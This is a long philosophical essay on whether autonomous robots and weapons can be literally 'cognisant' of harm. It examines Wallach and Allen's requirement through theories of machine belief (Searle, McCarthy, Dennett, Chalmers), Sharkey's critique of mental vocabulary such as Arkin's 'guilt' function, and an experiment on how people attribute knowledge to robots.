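# Can machines be "cognizant" of harmful consequences? Knowledge of harm, literal and metaphorical, in autonomous systems and weapons

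## The requirement that a machine be "cognisant" of harm

In *Moral Machines*, a book on building robots and software that take ethics into account, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen (2009) wrote that to minimise harm, an autonomous system, one that acts without a person steering each step, has to be "'cognisant' of possible harmful consequences of its actions". It also "must select its actions in the light of this 'knowledge'". They wrote that both requirements apply "even if such terms are only metaphorically applied to machines".

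The requirement comes from machine ethics, the attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish the field from computer ethics, which had mostly dealt with how people use computers. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), critics of the project, trace its name to a 1987 magazine article.

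Wallach and Allen base their condition on trust. They held that a machine with many uses, working away from its designers and owners, has to give people confidence that it will behave acceptably, and that traditional product safety can't provide this confidence on its own. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) quote the passage on the first page of *Towards an Ethical Robot* and built a small robot in response to it. Allen and colleagues had made the same argument more plainly in 2006, writing that the system "must be cognizant of possible harmful consequences and select its actions accordingly". That version doesn't put "cognizant" in quotation marks, use the word "knowledge" or comment on metaphor. The idea behind the remark about metaphor had already appeared in 2005, when Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial Morality*, gave the field's aim as artificial agents that "act as if they are moral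 agents".

### What product safety leaves out

Product safety standards already deal with harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sets out the definitions in ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. The standard defines severity as an estimate of how much harm one or more people could suffer in a hazardous event, and risk as the combination of severity and the probability that the harm occurs. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, as judged by society's moral concepts. An engineer who works to this standard therefore estimates harm and makes a moral judgement about it, but does so before the car is on the road, and nothing in these definitions requires the car itself to estimate harm.

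Allen and colleagues explain the next step with a toaster. A robot that short-circuits and starts a fire is no more tolerable than a toaster that does so, and ordinary safety engineering deals with both. An autonomous system that unknowingly causes harm may also be as blameless as the toaster, although its designers may not be. They argue that the system's blamelessness doesn't protect the people nearby. The designers can't always foresee the harm, either. Hundreds of engineers in different companies work on the parts of a complex machine, and possibly none of them understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. Engineers commonly find that they can't predict what it will do.

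Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject this. Engineers have always dealt with dangerous technology by adding safety features, such as sensors on lift doors and guards on lawnmowers, or by limiting where people use it, which is why chainsaws aren't taken into daycare centres. In their view, calling the result "moral" reduces ethics to safety. They aren't persuaded by appeals to unpredictability either. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this isn't an ethical problem because the program only plays Go.

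The critics have a good case about the label "moral". One contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) concedes that ethics is about more than preventing harm, but holds that preventing harm could still be part of a machine's morality. But the requirement hardly needs the word. Someone who finds "moral" pretentious can delete it and still want a machine that takes account of who might get hurt. The advice to restrict the context is sound where someone can restrict it, as in a game of Go. The context is much harder to restrict in one of the critics' own examples, a driverless car that has to react when a child runs into the road after a ball.

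### What the wording demands

Wallach and Allen packed three demands into one sentence, and a machine can meet some of them without meeting the rest.

The machine has to represent possible harms. It must have an internal state that stands for an outcome, such as "the person falls", and that is linked to an action the machine has not yet taken. A lift door doesn't meet this requirement. It reopens when its sensor registers an obstruction, but no part of the mechanism stands for a crushed hand. Sensing what is already there can't be enough, because most of the harms in question will never happen.

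The representation also has to count as knowledge. A robot could have a harm score for every possible action, but if a broken sensor supplied the scores, the robot wouldn't know which actions were harmful. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, use Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to show how ignorance can undermine a rule against harm. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, but a robot could still hand someone a glass of water without knowing that it is full of bacteria. Asimov later rewrote the law so that a robot may do nothing that "to its knowledge" will harm a human. Lin and colleagues respond that a criminal could have one robot place dynamite, another attach the cord and a third light it, so that no robot recognises what it is contributing to.

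Asimov's rewritten law excuses ignorance, so the less a robot knows, the less the law forbids it to do. Wallach and Allen, in *Moral Machines*, instead require the machine to have the knowledge, but their requirement doesn't specify how much is enough. Lin and colleagues ask whether a robot should keep people from working near X-ray machines because of a small risk of cancer. A robot that intervened over every such risk would never get to its job.

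Finally, the machine's choice of action has to depend on its representation of harm. A delivery robot that forecasts every collision correctly and logs the forecasts, but follows its planned route regardless, does not meet this requirement. A harder case is a robot that brakes for pedestrians because its makers wanted to protect the bumper. To an observer, it looks the same as a robot that brakes because it has predicted an injury, unless it fails to brake for a pedestrian too light to damage the bumper.

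Being cognisant of harm may also involve reviewing an act afterwards, as well as foreseeing its consequences. In a text on unmanned systems for BMLV (2010), Austria's defence ministry, Allen rejected the slogan "shoot first, ask questions later" because an agent can ask some of the questions first. He added that its ability to do so is often limited, so it has to return to the questions afterwards and calibrate its response for the next time. This qualification is sensible for an agent that learns, but it offers little to the people who faced the agent before it had learned.

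### If the words are only metaphors

Calling these words metaphorical lets people with different views of machine minds give an engineer the same instruction. Allen and colleagues reported that they disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program can properly be said to have a mind, a view that the philosopher John Searle calls "strong AI" and argues against. They agreed that people can work on getting machines to behave acceptably whatever they think about minds.

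Metaphor is a bad way to write a specification, though, because nobody can run an acceptance test on it. If "cognisant" and "knowledge" don't carry their usual meaning, it is unclear what Wallach and Allen have told the engineer to build.

*The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012), a roboticist's call for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting, takes an old test for words like "cognisant" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott complained that programmers give parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", which describe what the programmer hopes for rather than what the code does. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and proposed renaming the part "G0034" to see whether anybody is still convinced that it understands.

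Applying the trick to the sentence from *Moral Machines* gives a machine that contains G0034 about the harmful outcomes of its actions and selects its actions in the light of G0034. The machine still has a forecast and a link from forecast to choice, and an engineer could start building both now. But there is no longer any reason to trust G0034. In ordinary use, a person who knows something is at least right about it, and not by luck. If the metaphor drops that condition too, a random-number generator labelled "harm" and connected to the brakes would meet the requirement. Wallach and Allen can't have wanted this, since their aim was to minimise harm. Some of the literal meaning therefore has to stay, but their sentence doesn't specify which part.

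Sharkey also worries that words like "ethical" and "humane" act as "linguistic Trojan horses", because a reader who accepts one also takes in related human concepts that may not correspond to anything in the machine. "Cognisant" can do the same. Someone who accepts that a robot is cognisant of harm may also suppose that it cares about the harm or could be held accountable for it. The quotation marks in *Moral Machines* are meant to prevent this, but they are easy to drop.

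### How much of an ethical agent the machine has to be

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted ethical agents into four kinds, a scheme Alan Winfield summarises in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). Ethical impact agents are machines whose ethical consequences someone can evaluate, which includes every machine; a knife, for example, can chop food or kill. Implicit ethical agents are designed to limit bad effects, like the blunt plastic knife on an airline tray or a robot that stops when somebody walks in front of it. Explicit ethical agents can reason about ethics. Full ethical agents make explicit moral judgements and can justify them, and the only ones Winfield knows of are adult humans of sound mind.

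Wallach and Allen's requirement falls between the plastic knife and the adult human. A robot may halt for pedestrians without forecasting any injury, so a safe design isn't enough. But their wording doesn't call for a machine that can justify its actions. That leaves the explicit agents, where Winfield puts his own robot because it simulates the outcomes of its possible actions and then applies rules to choose among them. This is a generous use of "reasoning about ethics", since Winfield says he hard-coded those rules. It would be just as fair to say that he did the ethical reasoning beforehand and the robot only forecasts. This makes little difference to the requirement, because taking account of harm requires less than reasoning about ethics. Taking account of harm also doesn't commit anyone to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. Rebecca Reilly-Cooper,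 a philosopher who read the paper on the robot, pointed out that any plausible moral theory has to give consequences some attention.

Researchers also distinguish operational morality, which belongs to the people who design, order and deploy a machine, from functional morality, which is the machine's own capacity to take moral considerations into account. Yale Scientific gives the example of a robot caregiver whose designers can anticipate that a patient will refuse medication and program the response directly. Lin and colleagues say such robots presumably won't need to be able to evaluate the consequences of their actions, because their makers have already done so.

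Lin and colleagues then give three reasons why this won't be sufficient for many robots. Robots are becoming more autonomous. They will meet influences that their designers could not anticipate, because the surroundings are complex or because somebody uses the machine for a job it was not made for. And engineers can't predict how a complex robot will behave under new inputs. All three reasons amount to one, that designers can't foresee everything. This is a strong argument that somebody has to foresee the harm on the spot, but it doesn't show that the machine can, since the machine relies on a model that those same designers gave it or that it learned from data they chose. Allen and colleagues allow for this, writing that if there turn out to be clear limits on building such machines, people should stop relying on autonomous systems and involve humans more in the decisions.

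Sharkey thinks that talk of functional morality is a mistake from the start. In his example, the owner of a care home turns down the heating in winter to save money, and elderly residents get hypothermia. The law then requires the owner to install a thermostat that keeps the temperature permanently at a safe level. Sharkey asks whether anyone would call the thermostat ethical, or say it was behaving unethically if somebody changed the setting. He answers that people made the moral decision when they had the device installed, so this is operational morality. He considers a robot "not so different" because it too follows instructions that people wrote in advance.

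Sharkey doesn't mention that the example weakens Wallach and Allen's claim. They wrote that a system "must" be cognisant of harm if it is to minimise harm, but this device reduces harm very well while representing only the temperature of a room. It would heat an empty building in the same way. So the requirement can't apply to every machine. It could be true only of the multipurpose, untethered machines they had in mind, for which nobody can find a safe setting in advance and lock it. Wallach and Allen make a more cautious claim in another line of their book, which Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) quote in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*: advanced systems that rank actions by moral criteria are "preferable" to ones that ignore moral issues.

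The example is weaker as an argument that robots in general are like thermostats. Suppose the home replaces the thermostat with a controller that forecasts each resident's body temperature some hours ahead and turns up the heating whenever a forecast falls below a safe level. People still wrote its instructions and chose the threshold, so Sharkey's point about who made the moral decision stands. But this controller acts on a forecast of harm to particular people, so it is at least a candidate for what Wallach and Allen describe, which the ordinary thermostat was not. The remark about metaphor leaves open whether the controller knows that Mrs Jones is in danger.

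An engineer needs the answer because, as *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) points out, autonomous systems have no informal understanding of harm, so whatever the specification leaves vague will be missing from the machine. An official reviewing a new autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, needs to know whether "it recognises danger to civilians" describes something the weapon can do or only something its makers hope it will do. A court needs the answer because, if the machine is said to have "known" about the harm, everyone who built, bought or launched it can blame the machine.

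Meeting the requirement, or checking a maker's claim to have met it, takes several steps, and the early ones constrain the later ones. Someone must first decide whether "know" is meant literally, then set the standard a machine's information must meet to count as knowledge. They must also define the harm the machine should foresee, find a way for it to predict the consequences of each action, and check that it acts as it does because of those predictions. They must judge separately what language-model agents, which are large language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, know of harm. For weapons, they must also establish what the law of war requires to be foreseen, and by whom, before anyone tries to build a weapon that holds fire because of predicted harm. It should then be possible to say what the evidence supports.

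## Deciding whether "know" is meant literally

Someone who says that the care-home controller "knows" Mrs Jones is in danger may mean that it knows this in the same sense that a nurse does, which is literal attribution. Or they may find the word convenient for describing what the controller does, without claiming that it knows anything, which is as-if attribution. Wallach and Allen left the choice open. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it for roughly half a century, often by discussing thermostats.

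A landmine explodes when enough weight presses on it. Like the thermostat, it responds only to what it senses now. A robot like the one Winfield and colleagues built simulates the outcome of each action open to it before choosing one, so it has inner states that stand for events that haven't happened. A theory of machine belief that doesn't distinguish the robot from the landmine won't help much with questions about harm.

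### Whether a machine's states are about anything

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way a mental state is about something, as a belief that it's raining is about the weather. John Searle, the critic of "strong AI", separates intrinsic intentionality from as-if intentionality. A thirsty person really is in a state directed at drinking, while someone who calls a dry lawn thirsty only speaks as if the lawn were in such a state. Searle holds that as-if intentionality isn't intentionality at all. He puts words and maps in a third category, derived intentionality, because they are about things only through the people who use them. A harm score in a robot's memory would be like a word on a page, about a fall because an engineer reads it that way.

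Searle's argument is the Chinese room, a thought experiment he published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for answering Chinese notes in Chinese. His answers look like a native speaker's to people outside, but he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Many critics object that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes might understand. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. That reply assumes the man would notice if a system inside his head understood Chinese, which his critics don't accept.

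On Searle's view, none of the three machines knows anything, and the simulating robot differs from the landmine only in that people find it easier to talk about the robot as if it knew something.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go to the opposite extreme in *Going Whole Hog*, a book about the minds of large language models. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", as quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that ChatGPT "can know and believe things, desire things, and wonder about things". They argue that such models either have intrinsic intentionality or don't need it to think. They often do this by comparing the models with the whole range of human abilities, which suggests that sceptics ask more of machines than of people.

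Cappelen and Dever also identify a bad inference common in arguments about machines. A sceptic shows that a chatbot works by predicting text and concludes that it is "just" predicting text. By the same reasoning, "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" would imply "Michael Jordan is just a basketball player". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, make a similar complaint about the phrase "just next-token predictors". Likewise, saying that a landmine is "just a pressure switch" doesn't prove that it knows nothing. That conclusion may still be true, though, because describing the landmine's switch seems to leave nothing else to explain.

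Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave consciousness out of their argument. Searle would object, since he held that a state is intentional only if it could at least in principle become conscious. Their disagreement with him over intrinsic intentionality is therefore largely about whether knowing has anything to do with experience, and testing a robot among pedestrians would not settle that question.

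### When the description is worth having

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that people could make progress without settling this question. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, distinguishes between when it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine and when it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. An ascription can be legitimate without being very useful. McCarthy called it legitimate to say that a thermostat has beliefs, partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy, but he admitted that nobody needs to say so, because thermostats are easy to understand without it. Ascribing beliefs is most useful for machines whose structure people know only in part.

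He anticipated the reply that a programmer with the complete code could predict a program without mentioning belief. He answered that the program's present state is usually hidden, and that a full simulation of the program and its surroundings could run a billion times too slowly. People who repair machines also often find the fault by asking what the machine wrongly believes. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck, and the controller didn't know it had failed. Someone investigating a robot that has injured a person would start with much the same questions, asking whether the robot misjudged the danger or judged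 it correctly and couldn't stop.

McCarthy set conditions to prevent people from ascribing beliefs to anything they like. Write B(s, p) for "when the machine is in state s, it believes the sentence p". The sentences are the describer's, and the machine needn't contain them in any form. McCarthy judges a whole assignment B by its coherence, rather than defining each belief separately. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, include some obvious consequences of one another, and change sensibly as observations come in. Together with the goals one ascribes, they should make the machine's behaviour roughly rational, so that it does what it believes will achieve its goals.

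A rule of economy also applies when every belief in assignment B₁ appears in B₂, but B₂ has extra ones. If B₁ accounts for all the outputs and changes of state that B₂ accounts for, B₁ is better. This rule leaves stones with no beliefs. It leaves the simplest thermostat with three beliefs ("the room is too cold", "the room is too hot" and "the room is OK") and the goal that the room should be OK. McCarthy noted that the thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo or whether the heat is on.

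McCarthy didn't discuss landmines, but his rule of economy clearly applies to them. Someone could ascribe to a mine the belief that there is a weight on it and the goal of exploding when there is. Adding the belief that the explosion will kill somebody would explain nothing more about the mine's behavior, so the rule excludes it. The care-home thermostat has no beliefs about the residents for the same reason. The simulating robot is different because it turns aside exactly when its simulation ends in a fall, and we can't explain this without ascribing to it some belief about what would happen.

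The content of that belief is uncertain. The robot may believe that a person will fall, or only that a moving shape will enter a marked area, and either belief could explain the same movements. McCarthy expected such ambiguity to be rare. He compared the problem to solving a cryptogram, where nobody can prove a solution unique but people almost never find two, except when the cryptogram is very short. A small robot with one hazard to avoid is like a very short cryptogram, because its behavior gives little evidence for choosing between readings. The reading "it believes someone will get hurt" would be much better supported for a machine that avoided falls, burns and collisions alike, in settings that had little else in common.

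McCarthy also wrote that any theory for judging the morality of a machine's actions will need a theory of belief that defines statements such as "It believed the action would harm someone". He thought that no machine in 1979 had the necessary beliefs, and he doubted that people should build machines that could be judged morally, even once they were able to.

McCarthy described the philosopher Daniel Dennett's views as very similar to his own, but Dennett makes successful prediction the test of whether something has beliefs. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) use cars to illustrate Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. Someone taking the physical stance explains an engine by the chemistry of burning petrol. Someone taking the design stance explains that pressing the pedal opens a valve that lets in more air. Someone taking the intentional stance says that a self-driving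 car is signalling because it "wants" to change lanes. Dennett holds that a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them.

Dennett counted the thermostat as a believer at the bottom of the scale, and he denied that a machine gaining more sensors and uses becomes a genuine believer at any sharp point. The intentional stance predicts a landmine's behavior less well than the design stance does. If the mine wanted to kill soldiers, it would ignore a stray cow and wait until the whole patrol had gathered round. The design stance correctly predicts that it will do neither. The intentional stance is useful for the simulating robot, because anybody who treats it as trying to keep people from falling can predict roughly what it will do in a room where it hasn't been tried.

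Critics object that this makes belief depend on the predictor's ignorance, since a being that could calculate the path of every particle could predict a stockbroker without referring to beliefs or desires. Dennett replied that such a being would miss something real. The broker could have placed the same order through many physically different movements, and what they have in common shows up only in terms of what the broker wanted. McCarthy made a similar point by imagining robots living in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. The robots could know the physics of their world completely, but any simulation of it would run more slowly than the world itself, so they would still have to predict one another by considering what the others believed.

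Dennett's test has a more practical difficulty when people rely on a machine for safety. The intentional stance leads people to expect roughly human competence, but machines lack some abilities that people have. Stuart and Kneer note that users may regularly mispredict a robot that can't do something a human with the same objectives would do naturally. A pedestrian who thinks a car knows about people in the road will expect it to stop for someone lying down as well as for someone walking. If it doesn't stop for both, the prediction has failed, and by Dennett's standard the car knew less than the pedestrian supposed. This standard is useful to a safety reviewer because it makes "it knows about people in the road" a claim the reviewer can test.

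### Looking for the belief inside

Behaviour may not be enough, because two machines can behave alike for very different reasons, as with the robot that brakes for pedestrians only to protect its bumper. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what it leads to, regardless of whether it is realised in neurons or silicon. Representationalists add that some identifiable item inside the system must carry the content, so that one could in principle point to the belief that someone will fall.

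The standard objection is that such jobs are too easy to do. Temperature bends the metal strip in an old thermostat, and the bent strip switches the heating, so the strip has roughly the right kind of causes and effects. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a country's people exchanging radio messages in the pattern of a brain's nerve cells, and thought it absurd that this would give the country a mind. Functionalists can answer the thermostat case, at least, by describing the job more fully. A person's belief that the stove is hot combines with other beliefs and serves many purposes, such as keeping a hand away, warning a child or boiling an egg. The metal strip and the landmine's pressure plate each serve only one. The robot's simulated fall does somewhat more, since the robot compares it with the outcomes of other actions, but it may serve no other purpose. On this account, belief is a matter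 of degree, and the robot has little of it.

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that whether an inner state counts as a belief depends on how it came to control behaviour. A designer connected the thermostat's strip to the furnace because the strip indicates the temperature, so what the strip indicates explains the designer's behaviour. When an animal learns to flee, its own nervous system connects an inner state to flight because the state indicates danger. Dretske reserved belief for cases of learning. If he was right, a robot with hand-written rules about simulated falls has no more beliefs than the thermostat, while a robot that learned from its own collisions might have some. This result is odd from the standpoint of safety, because two robots could make identical forecasts and choices when only one had beliefs about harm, and an engineer could reasonably ignore that difference.

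Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to interpret a machine's internal mechanisms without first deciding whether it has a mind. He wants researchers to find propositional attitudes in AI systems and eventually to log them over time. These are attitudes towards a proposition, such as believing, desiring or supposing that it is hot outside. They include credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Because people disagree about whether machines have minds, he proposes "generalized" propositional attitudes, which can be described in ordinary technical words such as "model", "goal" and "probability". He writes that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, even though it may have no attitudes in the ordinary sense.

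Chalmers's distinction between what a system represents and the attitude it takes changes the argument about harm more than anything else in the recent philosophy of AI minds. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans", so finding those concepts doesn't show which proposition a system represents. Even finding the complete proposition doesn't show the system's attitude to it. The system might believe it, have it as a goal, give it a probability or merely suppose it while reasoning.

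The simulating robot supposes that it turns left, runs its internal model forward and arrives at "the person falls". It never believes that the person is falling. It is left with the conditional that if it turns left, the person will fall. A robot built to push people over would contain the same conditional and differ only in its goal. So an inspector who finds "the person falls" represented inside a machine has not yet shown that the machine recognises danger to people. Someone might say that the landmine's plate represents a weight, but nothing in the mine represents a death, either as a forecast or as an aim.

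Chalmers traces his project to "radical interpretation", a philosophical programme of the 1970s. Donald Davidson tried to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the person. In either version, an interpreter may find that several sets of beliefs and desires fit equally well, and then the log of a machine's thoughts would depend partly on the choices of whoever compiled it. Cappelen and Dever go further, arguing that studying a language model's mechanisms can't help people discover its mental states. The problem is smaller for a robot with a hand-built simulator, because its engineers decided which variable stands for the person and which for the hole, and anyone can compare those variables with the room. An inspector has no list of what the variables represent in a network that has learned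 its own internal code.

### Whether the word has simply grown

In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor rejects the assumption that psychological words apply primarily to people and only metaphorically to everything else. Biologists write that neurons prefer, plants and fruit flies decide, and bacteria communicate. She argues that they mean this literally and are justified in doing so. When a mathematical model that psychologists developed for human decisions also describes a fly's choices, the word "decide" applies literally to the fly too. Other scientific terms have been extended in the same way. On this view, human decisions are one case among several rather than the standard for the rest.

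*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes the same spread in the study of animal minds. Researchers first looked for cognition in primates, birds and dolphins, then in bees, ants and octopuses, and more recently in bacteria, plants and slime mould, which have no nerve cells. One interpretation is that cognition can arise in many differently built systems if they are arranged in the right way. Computers would be an obvious next case, but researchers still dispute the validity of the experiments and the strength of the data behind claims about AI cognition.

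A sceptic can object to Figdor that a shared equation proves very little, since a pendulum and an electrical circuit can obey the same equation and nobody concludes that the circuit swings. She can fairly reply that the model has to play the same explanatory role in both cases, within a science that studies both. Whether a machine can literally foresee harm then becomes an empirical question. Psychologists have models in which people foresee the result of an action by running a kind of inner simulation. If one of these models also fitted the simulating robot, with quantities that researchers could measure in both, "foresees" would apply to the robot as literally as it does to a person. Nobody needs a model of foresight to explain a thermostat or a landmine. But Figdor's own cases are biological, so researchers would have to show that such a model fits a machine before applying her conclusion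 to it.

### What becomes of the hedge

Wallach and Allen wrote that their requirement applies even if its terms are only metaphors. That qualification is unnecessary if McCarthy or Figdor is right, or if functionalists are right and the machine's states play a rich enough functional role. On these views, an engineer can try to build a machine that literally has beliefs about harm, and may succeed or fail as with any other engineering project. Dennett's view also makes the qualification unnecessary, but less reassuringly, because it leaves hardly any gap between a useful as-if description and a true one. Chalmers avoids the need for it by using terms that don't have to be excused as metaphors.

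If being cognisant of harm takes intrinsic intentionality, then Searle's argument implies that no machine can meet the requirement by running a program. If as-if knowledge is enough, as the remark about metaphor seems to allow, then anything would meet the requirement. Searle pointed out that people can describe anything as if it had a mind, including water that "tries" to get to the bottom of a hill. In the same sense, a landmine "knows" that someone is standing on it.

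The solution is to specify the robot's mechanism instead of using mental words as metaphors. Searle had no objection to computer simulation as such, but he pointed out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. A storm forecast still keeps boats in the harbour. Similarly, a robot doesn't have to understand its simulated fall to avoid causing a real one, provided that the forecast is accurate and controls what the robot does. Searle could accept both conditions because they only describe a mechanism. Specified this way, the requirement is compatible with all of these theories.

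Literal knowledge wouldn't make a machine safe. Cappelen and Dever warn against inferring from a system's bizarre mistakes that it has no mind, since children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, yet clearly have minds. They're right about children, but a five-year-old has a mind and still can't be trusted to drive. Someone could accept the entire Whole Hog Thesis and still judge that a machine knows too little about harm for its work. How much is enough depends on what knowledge requires beyond belief. Whether "know" is literal matters less for a machine's safety than for what people infer when they hear the word.

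### The case against the mental vocabulary

McDermott (1976) made the complaint about "wishful mnemonics" and proposed the renaming test in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, a polemic prompted by worry about the respectability of his own field. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a programmer who picks such a name is "until proven innocent" begging the question. McDermott thought the programmer was the person most likely to be misled.

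*Truly Part of You*, an essay on telling real knowledge from empty labels, gives another of McDermott's examples. Some early programs stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labelled points, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND, with nothing inside either point. If the second label is changed to G1073, the program now records that happiness is a G1073, which he said "looks much more dubious".

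Renaming works well as a test for knowledge of harm. Suppose a programmer stores the statement that a burn is a kind of HARM, and the robot only repeats it on request. Renaming HARM makes it obvious that the robot had only a word. Renaming every variable in the simulating robot makes the code hard to read, but the robot still turns aside when its model predicts a fall, and a patient outsider could watch the variables change and work out which one stood for the person. McCarthy's thermostat also passes, since he ascribed beliefs to it from its states and behaviour, and it had no labels to begin with. McDermott's complaint defeats any claim of machine knowledge whose only evidence is a name, but not literal attribution based on better evidence.

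Sharkey extends the complaint from programmers to the people who buy and approve weapons. His charge that words like "ethical" and "humane" are "Trojan horses" is most convincing when he turns to guilt. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed software meant to keep armed robots within the laws of war, proposed to give them a guilt function. Guilt in this design is a single number, V_guilt, which goes up each time the system registers an ethical violation, and the system relies on people to tell it about the violations. The rule is:

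IF V_guilt > Max_guilt, THEN the set of permitted lethal actions is empty.

Once the number passes a fixed threshold, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat that turns off the heating at a certain temperature, and suggests "weapons disabler" as a neutral name. He argues that guilt surely requires at least some awareness of one's own responsibilities, and that the robot has none. Arkin also contended that a robot which strictly follows the laws of war and its rules of engagement "does exhibit compassion" for civilians and the wounded. Sharkey answers that he might as well call his refrigerator compassionate because it has never stopped his children from taking food.

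Military officials talk this way too. Sharkey quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who told the *New York Times* that robots don't get hungry, aren't afraid and don't forget their orders. Sharkey remarks that all of this is also true of a landmine and of his washing machine. Johnson's statement would have sounded ridiculous about either of them, and it sounds like praise of a robot only because the listener has already begun to think of the robot as a soldier.

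A weapons disabler might still be worth having, but Sharkey objects to inferring from the name that it has the rest of a conscience. His case is stronger for "guilt" and "humane" than for "knows", because guilt that nobody feels is hardly guilt, while knowledge is less tied to feeling. People readily speak of what a company knows, for example. McCarthy drew a similar distinction when he wrote that intelligent behaviour won't require love and hate, although it will require beliefs.

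Defenders of the vocabulary reply that many technical terms began as metaphors. Electric current doesn't flow quite as a river does, and people speak of computer "memory" without supposing that a computer recalls things as a person does. Chalmers expects "belief" and "desire" to develop similarly, as researchers learn what AI systems need and replace crude everyday terms with more exact ones. He calls this conceptual engineering. He mentions the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's "belief*", a version of belief defined to avoid questions about consciousness. Like Wallach and Allen's quotation marks, the asterisk shows that the word isn't being used in its ordinary sense, but "belief*" also has a definition.

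This reply is right about how sciences acquire their words, but it depends on the new definition displacing the old meaning before anyone relies on the word for something important. Engineers can state a computer's memory as a number of bits, and no one's liberty depends on what "memory" means there. But people already use "knew that someone would get hurt" in criminal trials and in everyday blame. Jurors, patients and soldiers who hear it said of a robot won't have read the technical definition. Psychologists can test whether they take it as a metaphor anyway.

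### What people mean when they say a robot knew

To test it, Stuart and Kneer recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 513 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story in which "Jarvis" manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". The story stated either that Jarvis knew about the pollution or that Jarvis didn't. It ended either with a dry season and many people seriously ill, or with heavy rain and nobody affected.

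Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it. They then rated four statements shown on a single screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. If people attribute knowledge to robots only figuratively, they should prefer the statement with quotation marks or the one about having information when Jarvis is a robot.

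The differences between the four wordings were small, and they didn't depend detectably on whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot (p = .390). When the story stated that Jarvis knew, people on average agreed that he did in all three cases. Ratings of wrongness didn't differ detectably between the three either (p = .758). The action seemed worse mainly because Jarvis had known. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people attribute real knowledge to the robot and don't reinterpret it as metaphorical when given the chance.

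This agrees with Cappelen and Dever, who devote a chapter to arguing against treating "ChatGPT understands questions" as metaphor, loose talk or pretence. One of their arguments is based on when people retract what they have said. Someone who says loosely that it's three o'clock will normally correct this to two minutes past if pressed. If people spoke loosely about robots, we would expect them to back down in the same way.

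The experiment is a weaker test of this than it looks, however. The story contained the words "Jarvis knows this", with no quotation marks around "knows". A participant who then agreed that Jarvis knew may only have been reporting what the story said, much as a reader of *Pinocchio* would agree that the puppet told a lie. Participants could also agree with all four wordings, so someone who thinks that a robot "has information" in the fullest sense and "knows" in a thin one could give both the same high rating. Only 181 participants read about a robot, around 45 for each version of its story, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. A better experiment would describe what the robot sensed, predicted and did without using any word for knowledge, and then ask people to pick one description.

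Earlier studies that Stuart and Kneer review also had mixed results. In one experiment, people explained a robot's behaviour by its beliefs and desires much as they explained a human's, although they mentioned a robot's wants and needs less often. In another, by Banks, people attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved in the same way, but about 60 per cent said no when asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind. Those people may have been attributing mental states to robots only figuratively, or they may think, as McCarthy did, that a thing can have a few beliefs without having what anyone would call a mind. The studies can't distinguish between these explanations.

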